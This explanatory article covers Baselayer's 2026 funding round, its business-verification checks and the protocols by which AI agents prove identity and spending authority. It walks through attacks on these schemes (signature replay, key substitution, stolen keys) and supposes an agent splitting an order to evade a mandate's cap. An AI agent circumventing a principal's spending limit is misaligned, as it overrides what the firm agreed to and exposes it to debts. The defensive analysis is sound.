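# Baselayer's $35 million funding round and the verification of AI agents

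## What Baselayer announced in September 2026

Baselayer is a New York company that sells software to help banks and lenders check whether a business applying for an account or a loan exists, who owns it and how risky it is. On 22 September 2026 the company announced that it had raised $35 million, and launched what it calls identity infrastructure for AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as filling in forms or making payments, with little or no human input at each step. Once agents start placing orders and applying for credit on behalf of businesses, the companies that receive these requests must decide whether to trust a party they can't see, as banks already do with applicants.

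The funding was a Series A, usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital after seed money. The venture capital firm M13 led the round. A lead investor normally negotiates the terms and often puts in the largest share. In the same release, Baselayer (2026) claimed that one in five financial institutions in the country trust it.

The other reported participants are the venture firms Torch Capital, Picus Capital and Afore Capital, along with Matt Thompson of Socure, a company that verifies people's identities online. AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) names the same backers. VCBacked's *Baselayer* (2024), a directory entry for the company's seed stage, already listed Torch, Picus and Afore as investors, and Exa's *How Much Did Baselayer Raise?* calls Torch a lead investor. So earlier shareholders seem to have put in more money in a round led by a newer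 investor.

The closest thing to a stated purpose for the money comes from the lead investor, M13, which has a stake in the result. M13 reports on its website that the founders, Jonathan Awad and Timothy Hyde, are extending their service from businesses to the AI agents that transact for those businesses. This describes a general direction rather than a spending plan, but it differs from the purpose of the company's earlier funding. After the seed round of May 2024, Baselayer planned to scale its platform and add features to its generative AI model, according to Help Net Security's *Baselayer emerges from stealth and raises $6.5 million*. In August 2026, the funding-news site SignalBase was still describing new capital as a way to deepen the existing range of business checks.

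Baselayer's existing products grew out of a problem the founders had themselves. Crowdfund Insider's *Baselayer Emerges From Stealth With $6.5 Million Seed Round* (2024) reports that Awad and Hyde could not open a business account after several banks failed in early 2023, which left them unable to pay bills or vendors. The bank's manual review would have taken more than a month. They found that other new companies were waiting in the same queue and decided to build something to do the review faster.

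### How much the company has raised

The $35 million figure is undisputed, but published totals for all the money Baselayer has raised differ by a factor of about two. Crunchbase News, as relayed by the news aggregator Techmeme, gave a total of about $40 million. AlleyWatch, which tracks start-up funding, gave $82 million in its September report. On 3 August, seven weeks before the announcement, AlleyWatch (2026) had reported that Baselayer raised a $20 million Series A from investors including Koro Capital and M13, bringing its total to $47 million.

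AlleyWatch's totals come out exactly if one adds up every sum that the directories list. StartupIntros' *Seed funding round for Baselayer raising $20M in September 2024* counts three rounds worth $27 million in all. The largest is the $20 million of the title, and the $6.5 million of May 2024 is another. The missing half million turns up in StartupIntros' *Seed funding round for Baselayer raising $500K in February 2023*. From there the sums are short:

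- $0.5M + $6.5M + $20M = $27M, the StartupIntros total
- $27M + $20M = $47M, AlleyWatch's total in August
- $47M + $35M = $82M, AlleyWatch's total in September

The May 2024 seed ($6.5 million) and the September 2026 round ($35 million) are enough to account for the Crunchbase News figure of "about $40 million". Together they total $41.5 million, or $42 million with the half million. The gap between $42 million and $82 million consists of two sums of $20 million, one from the autumn of 2024 and one from August 2026. Each can be counted or left out independently, so there are four combinations, two of which total $62 million.

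| The $20M of autumn 2024 | The $20M of August 2026 | Total raised | Published figure it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a round of its own | Part of the $35M | $42M | Crunchbase News, about $40M |
| A round of its own | Part of the $35M | $62M | Neither |
| Not a round of its own | Separate from the $35M | $62M | Neither |
| A round of its own | Separate from the $35M | $82M | AlleyWatch, $82M |

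The 2024 sum is the less certain of the two. VCBacked also gives a figure of $20 million and dates the latest funding to October 2024, but it presents the figure as the total the company had raised. If that is right, StartupIntros may have mistaken a running total for a new round. The company would then have raised about $13 million that autumn, on top of an earlier $7 million, and its total today would be nearer $55 million if the August money belongs to the September round. Raising.fi's *Baselayer* lists only two rounds, one in May 2024 and one on 22 September 2026, and none in autumn 2024.

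The timing of the August sum is odd, because a company seldom closes one Series A at the start of August and announces another in late September with the same investor in both. Start-ups often collect a round in instalments, so the simplest explanation is that $20 million had arrived by August and the September announcement covered the whole $35 million. Only $15 million would then have been new since the summer. However, SignalBase reported that Koro Capital and M13 jointly led the August funding, and AlleyWatch's September list of investors omits Koro, which should appear there if it jointly led more than half the round. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the list also omits Founder Collective and Gilgamesh Ventures, which VCBacked names as investors.

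The lower total seems more likely, but the only evidence that somebody counted a 2024 total as a round, or that the August money was part of the September round, is that the sums fit. The trackers are not careful enough to settle the question. AlleyWatch gave the company's founding year as 2023 in August and as 2024 in September, when it also placed the company in San Francisco, and Raising.fi gives the year as 2008.

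If Baselayer has raised $42 million in total, five-sixths of it came in the round announced with its agent product. If the total is $82 million, the round accounts for a little over two-fifths, and investors had already put $47 million into the company before that announcement. AlleyWatch gives no valuation in either notice, and StartupIntros leaves its valuation field blank, so an outsider can't work out from these figures what share of the company the $35 million bought.

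### An order for $8,000 of goods

Suppose a supplier receives an order from an AI agent for $8,000 of goods on credit. The order includes a statement that the agent acts for a small building firm. The supplier has never dealt with the agent or the firm.

If the statement is true, the building firm is the agent's principal, the person or business an agent acts for. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent. A building firm might run its own agent, but a small firm would more likely rent one from a software company, and the operator and principal would then have different interests. The supplier is the relying business, which receives the agent's request and must decide whether to act on it.

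Credit makes the decision hard. If the money arrived with the order, the supplier would have little reason to care who had sent it, apart from the risk of stolen cards. On credit, the supplier ships the goods first and relies on someone to pay later, so it needs to know who that is and whether they agreed to it. It has five things to find out.

1. Is the building firm real? The name might belong to a company that somebody registered last week in order to collect goods and vanish, or to no company at all.
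2. Which agent is this? Anyone can copy a genuine firm's name from a public register and have an agent put it at the top of an order. Establishing who or what is making a request is called authentication.
3. Did the firm permit the order? The agent may really be the firm's own and yet have leave only to collect quotes, or to spend no more than $2,000. Establishing what the party making a request is permitted to do is called authorisation.
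4. Who answers for it? If the bill goes unpaid, the firm may blame the operator's software, and the operator may blame the way the firm set it up. The supplier would like to know before shipping which of them it can pursue.
5. Will the agent act as instructed? The firm might have allowed purchases of up to $10,000 and wanted $800 worth, and the agent might have misread the quantity. The firm is then real, the agent is the firm's, the order is within its limit, and it is still the wrong order.

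A good answer to one of these questions is of little use without the others. A supplier that checks only the firm may find ten years of trading and a clean credit record, then ship $8,000 of goods to an impostor who chose the firm for that record. If it checks only the agent, it may recognise the same software that placed an order last month but not know whether a solvent business is behind it. The firm's registration, the agent's identity, the permission and the party responsible are all facts that someone could record before the order arrives, but whether the agent will act as instructed has to be predicted.

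People who work on digital identity divide the problem in similar ways. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF* describes a service that checks which agent has turned up, who sent it, and whether that person authorised what it is trying to do. When the sender is a business instead of a person, the service has to check both that the business exists and that the agent is really acting for it, and a check designed for people won't necessarily establish that the business exists. Glover's *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* is closer to the supplier's case, because it covers agents that deal with other companies' suppliers and customers. Glover separates whom an agent represents from what authority it has, and adds the conditions under which it may act. An agent might be allowed to order goods for only one building site, or only until the end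 of the month, and a plain yes or no wouldn't record those limits. Glover expects pressure towards orders like the one in the example, but notes that most companies' agents still work inside the company that deploys them.

The trade has two names for the checks themselves. Know Your Business, or KYB, means checks that a business exists, who owns and controls it, and what risk it poses. It is Baselayer's established line of work, and it bears on whether the building firm is real. Know Your Agent, or KYA, is newer and has no single agreed definition. The common core is a set of checks on which agent is making a request, who is behind it and what it may do, but companies that use the label sell rather different things under it:

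- Vouched, which started out verifying people, offers agents lasting identities and profiles that others can verify. Biometric Update reports that it also runs a directory where organisations can report how agents have behaved and read each other's reports.
- Skyfire issues agents with credentials, meaning digitally signed statements that others can check, and combines them with a way to pay. Its aim, as Okta describes it, is to let merchants tell a legitimate purchase by an agent from malicious automated traffic. (Okta's venture arm has invested in Skyfire.)
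- KYA-OS, which Vouched developed and then donated to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, is an open extension to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. It adds a layer for identity and for delegation, the passing of authority from a principal to an agent.

These serve different purposes for the supplier. A signed credential could help it establish that the order came from a particular agent. A directory of past behaviour offers some evidence about whether that agent tends to do what its principal wants, if other companies have dealt with it before and reported on it. With either one, the supplier would still need a further check to establish that the building firm is a going concern that can pay $8,000 next month. Baselayer has been checking firms for years and now has a new product for checking agents.

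## How Baselayer checks whether a business is genuine

The United States has no national register of companies, so a supplier can't check in one place whether the building firm behind an order is real. Owners register a company with a state, and Baselayer's customer guide, *Business Verification Basics*, describes 50 separate state databases with different formats and update schedules. A company formed in Delaware that also operates in California and New York has three registrations. A sole proprietor, who trades without forming a company, often appears in no state register.

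In early 2023, when Baselayer's founders could not get a bank account, bank staff were working through records like these by hand. One founder, Timothy Hyde, had built a machine learning company and sold it to a Fortune 500 firm. Help Net Security reports that the two founders saw a use for his expertise in knowledge graphs, which store facts as a web of linked people, companies and addresses. Baselayer's product now combines a fast search of official records with a knowledge graph.

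### From a name to a rating

The basic check is called a Business Search. A bank only has to send the applicant's name and address, and a US state is enough for the address. It can also send a tax number, a website and the names of the company's officers. Baselayer says it typically responds in two to three seconds and covers more than 33 million active businesses.

The software first looks for the company in state records and grades the match. A name can match exactly, roughly or not at all, and an address can also match only by city or state. Matches are graded because honest applicants are often careless about their legal names. A firm registered as Harlow Building Services LLC may well apply as Harlow Builders, and a system that requires exact names would send it to a human reviewer. Baselayer's suggested rule accepts an inexact match on either the name or the address, but not both. An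 exact name with an address in the right state passes, as does a similar name with an exact address.

Baselayer next checks the tax number with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which confirms whether the number is valid and belongs to that business name. If the IRS system is down, Baselayer returns a blank and tries again later. In the meantime the bank can wait, skip the check, or open the account and freeze it if the number turns out to be wrong.

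The company's registration should also be active, both in its home state and in any other state where it operates. But Delaware and New Jersey often give no status, and Baselayer advises customers to review such cases before deciding. In Texas, the state tax office often marks a company as having lost its right to do business months before the Secretary of State's register changes, so Baselayer gives the two records equal weight there.

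None of this exposes an impostor who also has the firm's tax number, which the firm gives to any customer that has to report payments to the IRS. Comparing the applicant's name with the company's officers would help a little, but Baselayer recommends leaving that out of the basic check because the bank might then approve a smaller share of applications automatically. It treats an officer match as supporting evidence, unless the bank's product requires proof that an executive authorised the application. For stronger evidence, a bank can check the people involved separately. Baselayer's *Consumer Checks* recommends doing this for the applicant and for anyone who owns or controls 25% or more of the business, guarantees a loan, or can sign for the account.

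Finding those owners is harder than finding officers. State filings usually name directors, managers and a registered agent (whoever receives legal papers for the company), but most states don't record who owns the company. Baselayer can add people it finds on the company's website or LinkedIn, which helps identify founders missing from the filings. But someone who owns half the business through a second company and holds no office might not appear in any of these sources, so in practice the bank has to ask the business who owns it.

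To screen for sanctions, the software compares government lists with the details the applicant supplied and with what Baselayer already holds on the business. The most important list, from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), names people and organisations that Americans may not deal with. A confirmed match on that list gives the business the worst risk rating, whatever else the search finds. Other "watchlist" matches have quite different meanings. For example, a sample record from Socure, which builds Baselayer's checks into its own platform, contains a match with the Death Master File, a list of people who have died.

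The remaining checks look for signs that the firm does what it claims. A bank can request a website analysis, which covers the domain's age, whether the page is an empty placeholder, and any social media profiles and reviews. This can add 10 to 30 seconds. Postal data show whether the address is residential, vacant or a rented mailbox. Baselayer points out that a home address is normal for a consultancy but odd for a manufacturer.

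Baselayer also searches for liens (creditors' legal claims on property) filed by tax authorities and lenders. The company added liens, lawsuits and bankruptcies to its risk score in October 2025, according to *Updated Baselayer Risk Score* (Escrig, 2025). These records reveal some kinds of financial trouble, but a firm can be short of cash even if no one has sued it or filed a claim. Baselayer recommends that lenders also use credit bureau reports and bank account data.

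These checks produce two ratings, each graded A, B, C or F. The KYB rating reflects how well the applicant's details match official records. The risk rating covers debts, lawsuits, the age of the business and its recent applications. In the simplest setup, a C or an F on either rating sends the application to a human reviewer. Baselayer concedes that a customer who relies on the grades alone will know that an applicant failed but know less about why.

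### What the law requires of banks

Section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act requires a bank to collect a new business customer's name, address and tax number, verify them, check the customer against government lists and keep a record of what it did. The bank must form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is, but it can largely choose its method, using documents, databases or both. Baselayer, which sells database checks, describes state registers and the IRS as the sources that regulators expect.

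Since May 2018, a second rule, from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), has required banks to identify and verify anyone who owns 25% or more of a business customer, along with someone who has significant control over it. Banks must also understand what the customer wants the account for and monitor the account afterwards. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its amendments, a bank that detects possible money laundering or fraud has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report.

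Baselayer's guide doesn't mention that the ownership rules have since loosened. The Corporate Transparency Act had required most small companies to report their owners to a federal database, and banks expected to check customers' answers against it. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, which left banks little to check domestic firms' answers against. In February 2026 FinCEN also let banks stop repeating the ownership check each time an existing business customer opens another account. A bank still has to identify the owners at the start of the relationship, and again if it has reason to doubt what the customer told it.

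The supplier in the example doesn't have these duties. Like every American company, it must obey sanctions law, but no rule requires it to find out who owns a building firm before selling the firm timber. If it pays for a check, it will do so to avoid losing $8,000.

### Connections between firms

Each check described so far covers one applicant at a time, and a patient fraudster can pass them all. Registering a company is cheap, a tax number is free, and a website can be built in an afternoon.

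In a hypothetical case, Redfern Supplies borrows $60,000 in March and disappears, and the lender writes the loan off as fraud. In June two new firms apply to two other lenders. Aldgate Interiors gives a phone number that Redfern used. Marsh Lane Electrical has a director who was also a director of Redfern. Both firms have active registrations, valid tax numbers and no sanctions matches, so they look legitimate to the lenders.

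In a knowledge graph, every firm, person, phone number and address is a point, and a line joins any two that appear together in a record. A shared phone number links Aldgate to Redfern, a known fraud, and a shared director links Redfern to Marsh Lane. The graph therefore connects the two new firms, even though they have no details in common.

It is hard to tell how closely Baselayer's own graph follows this example. The link Baselayer documents most clearly is a shared address. It gives two businesses at the same address the same address number, so a bank can look up who else is there. Baselayer tells customers only that it stores phone numbers for "context/comparison", so it is unclear how much a shared number would count against Aldgate.

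Links can also mislead. Thousands of honest companies give the address of the service that helped them incorporate, so one fraud among them is not evidence against the rest. Baselayer warns about this case. Phone companies reassign numbers, and two directors with the same name may be different people. A link is a reason to look more closely at Aldgate and Marsh Lane, but a poor reason to reject them outright.

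The graph is also useless if nobody has recorded that Redfern was a fraud. The lender may have filed a suspicious activity report, but those are confidential, and other lenders can't search them. Baselayer says this is why it runs its Fraud Consortium. Members upload records of businesses they have written off because of fraud, and in return they can screen new applicants against everyone's uploads. Baselayer renews access only for members that keep contributing, which discourages them from searching the pool without adding to it. A match shows how many organisations reported the business, but never which ones. In June 2026, Baselayer (2026) announced a simpler way to upload records and new ways to search them.

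Anonymity probably makes lenders more willing to share, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. It isn't always clear whether a business committed fraud or failed soon after borrowing, and the lender who lost the money decides which to report. A confirmed match in the pool, like an OFAC match, drops the risk score to zero and the rating to F. The next lender can't ask the first one what happened, and a firm that suspects somebody reported it wrongly can't look up the matching rules, because Baselayer keeps them in a support centre for customers.

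Besides fraud, a single lender will miss credit stacking, in which a business borrows from several lenders before any of them knows about the other loans. Suppose a firm has $6,000 left over each month and applies in the same week to four lenders, each offering a loan that costs $5,000 a month to repay. Each lender calculates that the firm can afford its loan, but all four together would cost $20,000 a month. Lien records come too late to help, because a lender usually files its claim around the time it lends, and by then the other three may have already decided.

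Baselayer also uses applications as an earlier sign of risk. It records which businesses apply to the institutions in its network, and gives a C or an F for risk to any business that draws inquiries from more than four of them within seven days. This can also flag an honest firm comparing offers from five lenders, or a company whose bank has just collapsed. A start-up in the same position as Baselayer's founders in 2023 would cross the threshold today if it applied to five banks in a week and all five used Baselayer. It could then end up in the manual review that the founders started the company to avoid. Being less than six months old would also count against it.

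### How often a flag is right

The harm from such mistakes depends on how many there are, and because fraud is rare, even a good check makes a lot of them. The figures below are invented for illustration and don't describe Baselayer's product.

A hypothetical bank receives 100,000 applications, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its software flags 90% of the fraudulent applications and 5% of the honest ones.

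| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 flagged firms, 900, or about 15%, are frauds, although the software catches nine frauds in ten. Honest firms outnumber frauds by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small percentage of them still produces a large number of false flags.

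Whether 15% is good enough depends on how the bank handles flagged applications. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each one, the bank pays for 3.25 hours of work per fraud caught, which is well worth it if the average fraud costs tens of thousands of dollars. If the bank rejects every flagged firm automatically, it turns away 4,950 honest businesses to stop 900 frauds. Baselayer suggests that customers consider extra review or rejection for applicants rated F. *From KYC to KYB* (Romeo, 2026) cites Kyle Mack, who runs the rival KYB company Middesk, as arguing that mismatches and missing data also put sales at risk.

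In this example, a pass is more reliable than a flag. About one in 940 firms that pass is a fraud, compared with one in 100 before the check. Reducing false alarms would do the most to make flags more reliable. If the software flagged only 1% of honest firms, there would be 990 false alarms instead of 4,950, and 48% of the flags would be correct.

To fill in this table for Baselayer, a bank would need to know what share of frauds the product catches and what share of honest firms it flags. Baselayer's public guides include neither figure. They give response times, the number of businesses covered and the share of tax numbers the service can check with the IRS (about 99%, according to Baselayer), but none of these is an error rate.

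Baselayer's marketing figures don't show how well it detects fraud. A company tagline reproduced by UI UX Showcase, a gallery of website designs, promises to raise automatic approvals "by up to 44%". The August 2025 announcement of Baselayer's partnership with Socure, carried by FF News, promised that customers could onboard "100% of good business applications", which taken literally means that no honest firm is ever turned away. A bank could achieve both results by approving everyone, so neither figure is meaningful without the share of frauds that got through.

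A large lender could measure much of this itself. Baselayer accepts files of up to 40,000 searches at a time, so the lender could submit old applications whose outcomes it already knows. If 1% of the applications in a full file were frauds, it would contain about 400 of them, enough to estimate the catch rate to within roughly three percentage points. But the test would probably overstate how well the product works, because today's records include dissolutions, lawsuits and fraud reports filed after the firms applied. A fair test would have to use the records as they stood when each firm applied. The lender also doesn't know how the firms it rejected would have turned out.

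### How many institutions use it

Baselayer's network can only count applications to institutions that take part, so its ability to detect fraud depends on the size of its customer base. Suppose one lender in five takes part, and a fraudster applies to ten lenders chosen at random within a week. On average, two of the ten applications reach the network. The chance that at least five do, the number needed to cross the threshold, is about 3%. If half of all lenders took part, it would be about 62%. The true chance may be higher than 3%, because real fraudsters don't choose at random. They probably prefer online lenders that decide quickly, which are also the most likely to buy automated checks.

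When Baselayer launched in May 2024, Crowdfund Insider reported that it had more than 20 customers, and Help Net Security reported almost 30. That September, FF News' *Baselayer Joins American Fintech Council (AFC) To Promote Responsible AI* reported almost 40, but for the same six months before the launch, so the rise from 20 to 40 may not reflect growth.

Later sources give much higher figures. VCBacked lists over 1,900 financial and government institutions in an entry from October 2024 or later. By August 2025, FF News was describing a network that draws fraud and risk signals from over 2,200 financial institutions. A year later, SignalBase still gave the figure as "more than 2,200".

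Baselayer would have had to sign around nine new institutions every working day to go from about 40 customers to 2,200 in eleven months. An undated Built In LA profile lists 21 employees and more than 2,000 clients. It seems much more likely that Baselayer changed what it counts than that a company of that size sold to institutions at such a rate and then added almost none for a year.

Judging by the launch coverage, the change may have been that Baselayer began counting the institutions its partners serve. One early customer was LoanPro, whose software manages loans for other companies. Crowdfund Insider put LoanPro's reach at more than 25 million accounts across over 700 banks and lenders. Baselayer gave its own reach at the time as more than 25 million potential business accounts, so it seems to have been including LoanPro's accounts. If it later counted institutions the same way, LoanPro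 alone would supply about a third of the 2,200, and a few more such partners could supply most of the rest. This would fit both the sudden jump and the flat year that followed, but no published source confirms it.

Baselayer also claims that one in five financial institutions trust it. In mid-2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation insured about 4,400 banks and savings institutions, and the National Credit Union Administration insured about 4,400 credit unions. One in five of those 8,800 institutions is 1,760. Mergers have been shrinking both groups, so one in five was probably a little lower in September 2026.

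Baselayer lists 2,200 institutions, and it would meet that threshold if at least 80% of them were banks or credit unions. Its customers also include online lenders, payment companies and public agencies, and it doesn't publish how many of each it has. Counting the other lenders as financial institutions wouldn't necessarily make the claim true, because the total would then have to include all the lenders that don't use Baselayer. The 2,200 would be exactly one in five if the country had 11,000 financial institutions.

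The claim could therefore be true if "trusts" is read generously to include any institution whose loan software runs Baselayer's checks. One in five looks too high as a count of banks and credit unions that chose the product and pay for it. The broader count may be the relevant one for detecting credit stacking, since an application that arrives through a partner's software can still reach the network, but it is a much poorer guide to how many institutions compared Baselayer with its rivals and preferred it.

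## How an AI agent proves its identity and its permission

The supplier could use Baselayer's established checks to confirm that the building firm named on the $8,000 order is genuine. It also needs authentication to find out whether the firm's agent sent the order, and authorisation to find out whether the firm agreed to it. The supplier can answer either question without knowing anything about the other.

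Authenticating an agent doesn't show that it has permission for what it is doing. A firm's own agent could place an order when it is authorized only to collect quotes. A genuine permission also doesn't show that the firm gave it to whoever presents it. If the firm signs a document allowing the purchase of $10,000 of timber, a thief could find a copy in a hacked mailbox and attach it to an order for delivery to a lock-up.

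Digital signatures do most of the work in both checks.

### How a digital signature works

Signing starts with software generating two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the signer's software uses the message and the private key to calculate a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature fits the message, but they can't use that key to sign.

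Because messages vary in length, the software first reduces each one to a short fingerprint, or hash. Changing "8 pallets" to "80 pallets" produces a completely different hash. As an example with unrealistically small numbers, suppose the agent's public key is the pair 33 and 3, its private key is 7, and the hash of the order is 4.

- To sign, the agent raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
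- To check, the supplier raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash, so the signature is valid.

If someone had altered the order on the way and its hash were now 9, the supplier would still get 4 from the signature and know that something was wrong. The powers 3 and 7 undo each other because 33 is 3 × 11, and the software chose them so that 3 × 7 is one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). Anyone who can factor 33 can therefore work out the private key. Real keys of this type use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody has published a practical way to factor.

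A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this message. A thief who copies the key can produce equally valid signatures. The key also doesn't identify its owner, and a fraudster can generate a key pair as easily as anyone else, so the supplier has to find out from another source whose key it is.

### A signed order, step by step

An online order travels as an HTTP message, the format browsers and websites use to exchange data. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a general method for signing these messages, called *HTTP Message Signatures*. It is a toolkit rather than a complete security design, so each use needs further rules about what to sign and where to find the keys.

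Web Bot Auth is the set of rules for automated traffic. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) gives the current version, which an IETF working group approved as its own draft on 1 September 2026. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which screens traffic for websites, and Major works at Google. The draft may still change, but its main steps are clear enough to illustrate with the $8,000 order.

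1. The agent's software writes the order and lists the parts that the signature will cover. These must include the supplier's domain name and the web address where the operator publishes its public keys. The software adds the time of signing, an expiry time and a code that identifies the key, and then signs.
2. The supplier's server fetches the list of public keys from that address over an encrypted connection and picks the key with the matching code. It can keep a copy for later orders.
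3. The server rebuilds the signed text from the order it received and checks the signature against the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a covered part.
4. The server compares the expiry time with its own clock and rejects the message if it is late. Meunier and Major recommend that a signature last no longer than 24 hours.
5. To catch a replay, in which someone sends a copy of a genuine message again, the server can require each signature to include a number that the agent uses only once. If the number turns up a second time, the server rejects the message. Web Bot Auth leaves each website to decide whether to require this.

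The weak point for a supplier is in the first step, because a signature that covers only the compulsory parts doesn't cover the body of the message, which contains the goods, the quantity and the delivery address. Someone who can read the supplier's traffic logs could copy the signature from an agent's 9 a.m. request for the price of a pallet of bricks and attach it to an $8,000 order for copper pipe at 4 p.m. The order would pass every check above if the signature lasts 24 hours and the supplier doesn't require single-use numbers.

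The agent can prevent this by also signing a hash of the body. Meunier and Major leave that optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages and has no body worth protecting. A supplier that ships goods based on a signed message should require it. Under the IETF standard, the supplier's server can refuse the request and list what the agent must sign.

The second step can also be exploited if a supplier stores all the keys it has fetched together and searches them by key code alone. A fraudster could publish a key at its own address and place one small order so that the supplier stores the key. It could then sign the next order with the same key but give a respected operator's address. The supplier would find the key, see that the signature is valid, and credit the order to the respected operator. That operator would never know, because nobody consulted its list. Meunier and Major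 therefore require servers to look up the address and the key as a pair.

### What the supplier learns from the signature

When all five steps succeed, the supplier knows that the order came from whoever controls a certain web address. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is benign, or whether the request is authorised. They want a website to be able to recognise a party it has dealt with before, which will help the supplier more as the agent places more orders. On the first order, the supplier gets little more than a name to start a record under, and an operator with a bad record can switch to a new address.

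The name may also be less specific than the supplier would like. Under Web Bot Auth, the company that provides an agent is expected to own the signing key, and a software company might serve thousands of building firms with one agent and one key. The signature would then show which company's software sent the order, but not which customer it was for. An operator can use separate keys for agents that it wants websites to tell apart. If each building firm's agent has its own key, the supplier can authenticate that agent and not just the product the firm rents.

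The draft has no procedure for revoking a key. If a key is stolen, the operator can delete it from the published list, but a supplier with a stored copy of the list won't notice until it next refreshes that copy. The draft's sample list allows copies to last a day, so a thief could go on signing orders for up to a day after the operator discovers the theft.

If the supplier can't reach the list, it can't tell whether the message is valid. The operator's website may be down. Meunier and Major advise servers to record such a message as unverified rather than invalid. A news site might reasonably let an unverified agent read a page, while a supplier offering credit can wait an hour and try again.

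### Visa's registry of approved agents

A payment company can vouch for agents that a merchant has never dealt with. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, and it builds on the same IETF standard, according to Visa's current merchant guide, *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. As before, the merchant rebuilds the signed text and checks the signature with the agent's public key. But merchants check the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Under Web Bot Auth alone, a fraudster can publish a key in minutes. A fraudster would need Visa's approval to appear in the registry, so the protection depends on how carefully Visa vets applicants.

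Visa also restricts its signatures more tightly. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the notes published with its sample code, each signature is valid only once, for one website, one page and one operation, so nobody could reuse the signature from a request for the price of bricks to order copper pipe.

Visa describes the signature as evidence that the agent has the user's permission to act, but the signature only marks the operation as browsing or payment. A signature marked for payment could accompany an $800 order or an $8,000 one. The agent can also send payment details and data showing whether the customer already has an account with the merchant. The payment details wouldn't help this supplier, because the building firm wants credit and isn't paying by card. The supplier would still need to know how much the firm had agreed to spend.

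### Checking the order against a mandate

A spending limit belongs in a mandate, a signed record of what a principal has allowed an agent to do, the limits on that permission and when it expires. For example, the building firm might sign a mandate on 1 September and the $8,000 order might arrive on 24 September.

| Field | The firm's mandate | The order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The building firm, with its signature | Placed in the firm's name | Pass |
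| Agent | The public key of the firm's agent | Signed with the matching private key | Pass |
| Permitted action | Buying timber and fixings on credit | Timber, on credit | Pass |
| Spending cap | $5,000 per order | $8,000 | Fail, by $3,000 |
| Expiry | 30 September | 24 September | Pass |
| Revocation | Address of a list of cancelled mandates | Mandate not on the list | Pass |

The supplier should reject this order or ask the firm to approve it, even though every signature is valid and the agent is the right one. If the supplier ships anyway and the firm refuses to pay, the signed document the supplier holds will show that the firm had not agreed.

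The firm's signature shows that somebody with the firm's key granted the permission, but the supplier must also find out whether that key belongs to a genuine business. The agent's public key stops a thief from using the mandate. Someone who copies the mandate from the hacked mailbox can show it to the supplier, but can't sign an order without the agent's matching private key.

The firm has to describe the permitted action in terms the supplier's software can check. The software can compare "timber and fixings" with product categories. If the firm had written "materials for the Elm Street job", nobody at the supplier could tell whether that included decking.

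A mandate expires automatically, but revoking it early works only if the supplier checks a list of revoked mandates before each order. If the firm dismisses its software company on 10 September and the supplier last checked the list on the 9th, the mandate will still appear valid. Issuing a mandate for two days instead of a month limits how long it could be misused after being revoked.

An agent can get around the cap by splitting an $8,000 order into two $4,000 orders, each of which passes. The *Payment Mandate* in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has separate fields for the permitted range of a single payment and for a budget, which caps the total when an agent uses the same mandate repeatedly. With a budget of $5,000, the first $4,000 order leaves $1,000, so the second fails.

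Even then, someone has to track the total spent. If the agent sends one $4,000 order to this supplier and another to its competitor, each sees a mandate with $5,000 unspent. When the buyer pays by card, the card network or the company that issued the payment details can add up both purchases. If the suppliers each offer their own credit, no company between them does this, and the firm could end up owing $8,000 under a $5,000 budget. A business can borrow from four lenders in a week for the same reason, because none of them sees the other loans.

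### Where the permission comes from

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) is an early research proposal for this design. It builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the systems behind "sign in with Google" buttons and the permissions that let one app read data held by another. An agent carries three digital tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token records that the user authorised the agent and within what limits. A website can trace an action back to the person who authorised it and keep that record as evidence. The paper does not include a trial, so it doesn't show how often such a system would go wrong in use.

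South and colleagues also propose translating ordinary-language instructions into precise access rules that people can audit. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for senior managers from the consultancy Public Digital, Loosemore (2026) describes the "genuinely new problem" as turning what a person asked for into limits that another organisation can check. The owner of the building firm is likely to say "get the timber for Elm Street, and don't go mad", which a person or a system then has to turn into a $5,000 limit.

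*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification for Google's AP2, has the agent draft the mandate once it has worked out what the user wants, but doesn't specify how the agent works that out. The owner then reads and approves the draft on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary predictable code rather than a language model. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it also requires ordinary code for every check on a mandate. An agent can't get past such a check by persuasion. But if it misunderstood the budget and drafted a cap of $50,000, the only remaining safeguard is an owner who reads the screen before approving.

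AP2 offers two ways to authorise a purchase. If the owner is present, the supplier signs a list of the goods and the price, and the owner approves that exact list. If the owner is away, the owner approves an "open" mandate in advance, which sets the limits and includes the agent's public key. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a particular purchase and sends both mandates to the supplier. The supplier checks that the closed mandate refers to the list it signed and that the list is within the limits.

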